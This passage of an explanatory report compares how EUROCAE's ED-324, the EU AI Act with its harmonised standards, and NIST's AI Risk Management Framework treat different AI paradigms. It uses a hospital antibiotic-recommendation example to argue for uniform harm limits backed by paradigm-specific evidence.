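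The joint industry standard is narrower than EASA's latest guidance. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the standard's title, which describes guidance for aeronautical systems "implemented with Machine Learning", and a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave an earlier target of June 2026. A separate report, due in June 2027, will examine what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. None of the group's other planned documents has symbolic, hybrid or generative AI in its title.

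EUROCAE's earlier *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) could mislead readers about this scope because it called the draft a standard for products "implementing AI". The group does recognise other techniques, as EUROCAE (2024) had already announced a joint classification of them. Complying with ED-324 may therefore not be the right way to get a rule-based planner certified.

### The AI Act: a broad law with unfinished standards

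The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Act's introductory text includes machine learning and approaches based on logic or encoded knowledge. It excludes systems that only carry out operations automatically under rules that people alone have defined. The hospital's rule base probably counts as AI because its engine chains rules together to reach a conclusion about each patient. A screen that displays a fixed dosing chart probably would not.

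Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include AI in some regulated products and in listed uses such as recruitment. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics they used, and the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article sets no numerical target. Since a system with high average accuracy can still make dangerous errors, the Act's separate requirement for risk management is at least as important.

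These duties are neutral in principle, but their details fit machine learning best. Article 15 mentions poisoned training data, adversarial examples and feedback loops in systems that continue to learn. Article 10 has detailed requirements for training data, but for systems built without training a model, it applies only to the test data. The provider of the classifier would have to examine how its records were collected and labelled. The Act has no comparable article on where a rule base's knowledge came from or who checked it. The requirements for risk management and accuracy still cover a false rule, but the Act gives the provider less guidance on how to find it.

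The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models because the same model can go into many systems. A model counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks, whether or not it generates content. Large language models are the main example. Developers must prepare technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on their models. If a model has "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

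The developer's compliance doesn't show that a hospital program built on the model is safe. If that program is a high-risk system, its provider must also test the whole program to meet Article 15.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal benefits from a "presumption of conformity", and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. The Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* adds that the presumption applies only to requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including accuracy and robustness, all for high-risk systems. It has endorsed a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but the code carries no presumption of conformity.

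The first of these standards, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes its requirements for a quality management system, the set of procedures an organisation uses to control its work. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives its entry into force as 14 October 2026. The standard can apply to a provider of any kind of AI, but a company with good procedures can still release an inaccurate system. An existing certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, isn't a substitute for EN 18286, because the Commission found that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the Act's.

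Standards for measuring the systems themselves are further behind. Three CEN-CENELEC drafts went out for comment in May: *AI Risk Management* (2026), *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which covers logging, and *prEN 18282*, which covers cybersecurity and is forecast for publication in January 2027. Accuracy and robustness originally shared one project, which began in May 2025 according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN, the German standards body, now lists *Part 4: Accuracy* and *Part 5: Robustness* as separate projects that began on 4 August 2026.

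Before the postponement, JRC, the Commission's research service, noted that the Act's high-risk requirements were due to start applying in August 2026. The Commission then proposed to link their start to the availability of standards and other tools, as ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports. The law as adopted has fixed dates, which The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

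The robustness standard could still miss the first date. EN 18286 took about nine months from the start of public comment to publication, and another three to take effect. At that pace, the robustness draft would have to go out for comment by about the end of 2026, less than five months after its project began. The drafters can, however, reuse work from the earlier joint project. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary shortcut that skips the final vote if the response to a draft is positive. Any comments are then held over for the next version, so a gap that a reviewer finds could remain in the first.

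The legal duty applies even without a standard. Providers would have to demonstrate robustness in some other way, without the presumption of conformity, and authorities would have less guidance for comparing different providers' evidence.

### NIST's general framework and specific metrics

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, covers every kind of AI. It has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets each organisation choose its own measures. The hospital could use it for all four programs, but the framework sets no pass mark. The framework's Generative AI Profile describes risks that are specific to generative AI or made worse by it, such as "confabulation", NIST's term for hallucination.

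NIST's *Metrology Center* offers a public catalogue of metrics and test methods linked to the framework. It includes attack success rates for classifiers, benchmarks for language models, tests of whether an agent misuses its tools, and several measures for sets of rules. Anyone can propose an entry, and reviewers discuss it in public. NIST doesn't endorse the methods or judge whether they suit a particular use.

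"Decision set overlap", a measure for rule sets, counts the cases that more than one rule classifies, whether or not the rules agree. In the six-rule draft of the antibiotic program, a patient with sepsis and a fever triggers three rules that all recommend piperacillin. An allergic patient with a severe infection triggers one rule for piperacillin and another against it. Each patient adds one to the overlap, although the rules conflict only for the second.

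"Decision set coverage" is the number of rules in the smallest set that reaches every class, which here means every drug. It can't reveal a patient whom no rule covers. Both measures come from research on readable rules learned from data, and NIST lists them under explainability. They could help the hospital decide whether doctors will find the rules easy to follow, but the hospital would still need a solver to find the faults.

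Metrics for generative AI can be equally hard to interpret. The catalogue defines "compliance rate" as the percentage of prompts a model complies with. A high rate is good when the prompts are reasonable and bad when they are dangerous, so the rate means little without a description of the prompts.

### Neutral rules or separate ones

The main argument for technology-neutral rules is that the technique makes no difference to the person harmed. A patient with a severe penicillin allergy needs the same protection whether a rule or a neural network recommends the drug. If every program had to meet the same limit on such recommendations, developers couldn't avoid it by switching techniques. Regulators also wouldn't have to decide whether a learned decision tree is symbolic before they knew which limit applied.

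The history of the AI Act only partly supports the common claim that neutral rules also last longer. The Commission's 2021 draft defined AI by a list of techniques, which legislators later replaced with the present definition. The old list included machine learning, so it would have covered today's language models. But the draft had no duties designed for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them. Duties can therefore become outdated even when the definition of AI still covers new technology.

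The strongest case for separate rules concerns evidence. Suppose a regulator let the providers of all four antibiotic programs demonstrate robustness by adding errors of 5% to patients' blood results. The rule base could pass even if one of its rules had a reversed inequality that affected only a few patients. The language model could pass and still change its recommendation when a nurse rewords the notes. Each provider would have met the same requirement with a test that missed one of its program's most likely faults.

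Separate rules take years to write, and systems outside the first category have to wait for theirs. They can also encourage developers to describe a product as whichever type has the easier test. EASA's distinction between an inference engine and fixed code could create this incentive, since moving the same logic from one to the other might change which requirements apply.

Many of these documents omit symbolic AI, but existing standards for software with written specifications partly fill the gap. It made sense to start with neural networks, for which the older methods were inadequate. However, conventional software standards don't cover whether the medical knowledge in a rule base is sound, and they are little help in assessing a policy learned in a simulator.

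The better solution is to set the same limits on harm for every paradigm and require different evidence for each component. EASA's approach comes closest, because the risk determines how much evidence an applicant needs and, in the proposed guidance, the paradigm affects the kind of evidence. For the antibiotic hybrid, the hospital would provide error rates and data records for the classifier, an exhaustive check of the 40 rules, and a test of the complete program on the ward.

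The AI Act could work in a similar way if its standards supply the detail that the law leaves out. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says the planned accuracy standard will cover concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector, but it does not mention different paradigms. Other draft standards cover particular tasks, such as computer vision and language processing. These may help a provider whose network analyses scans or notes, but a provider of a rule base for choosing antibiotics would still have to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means and how to prove it.
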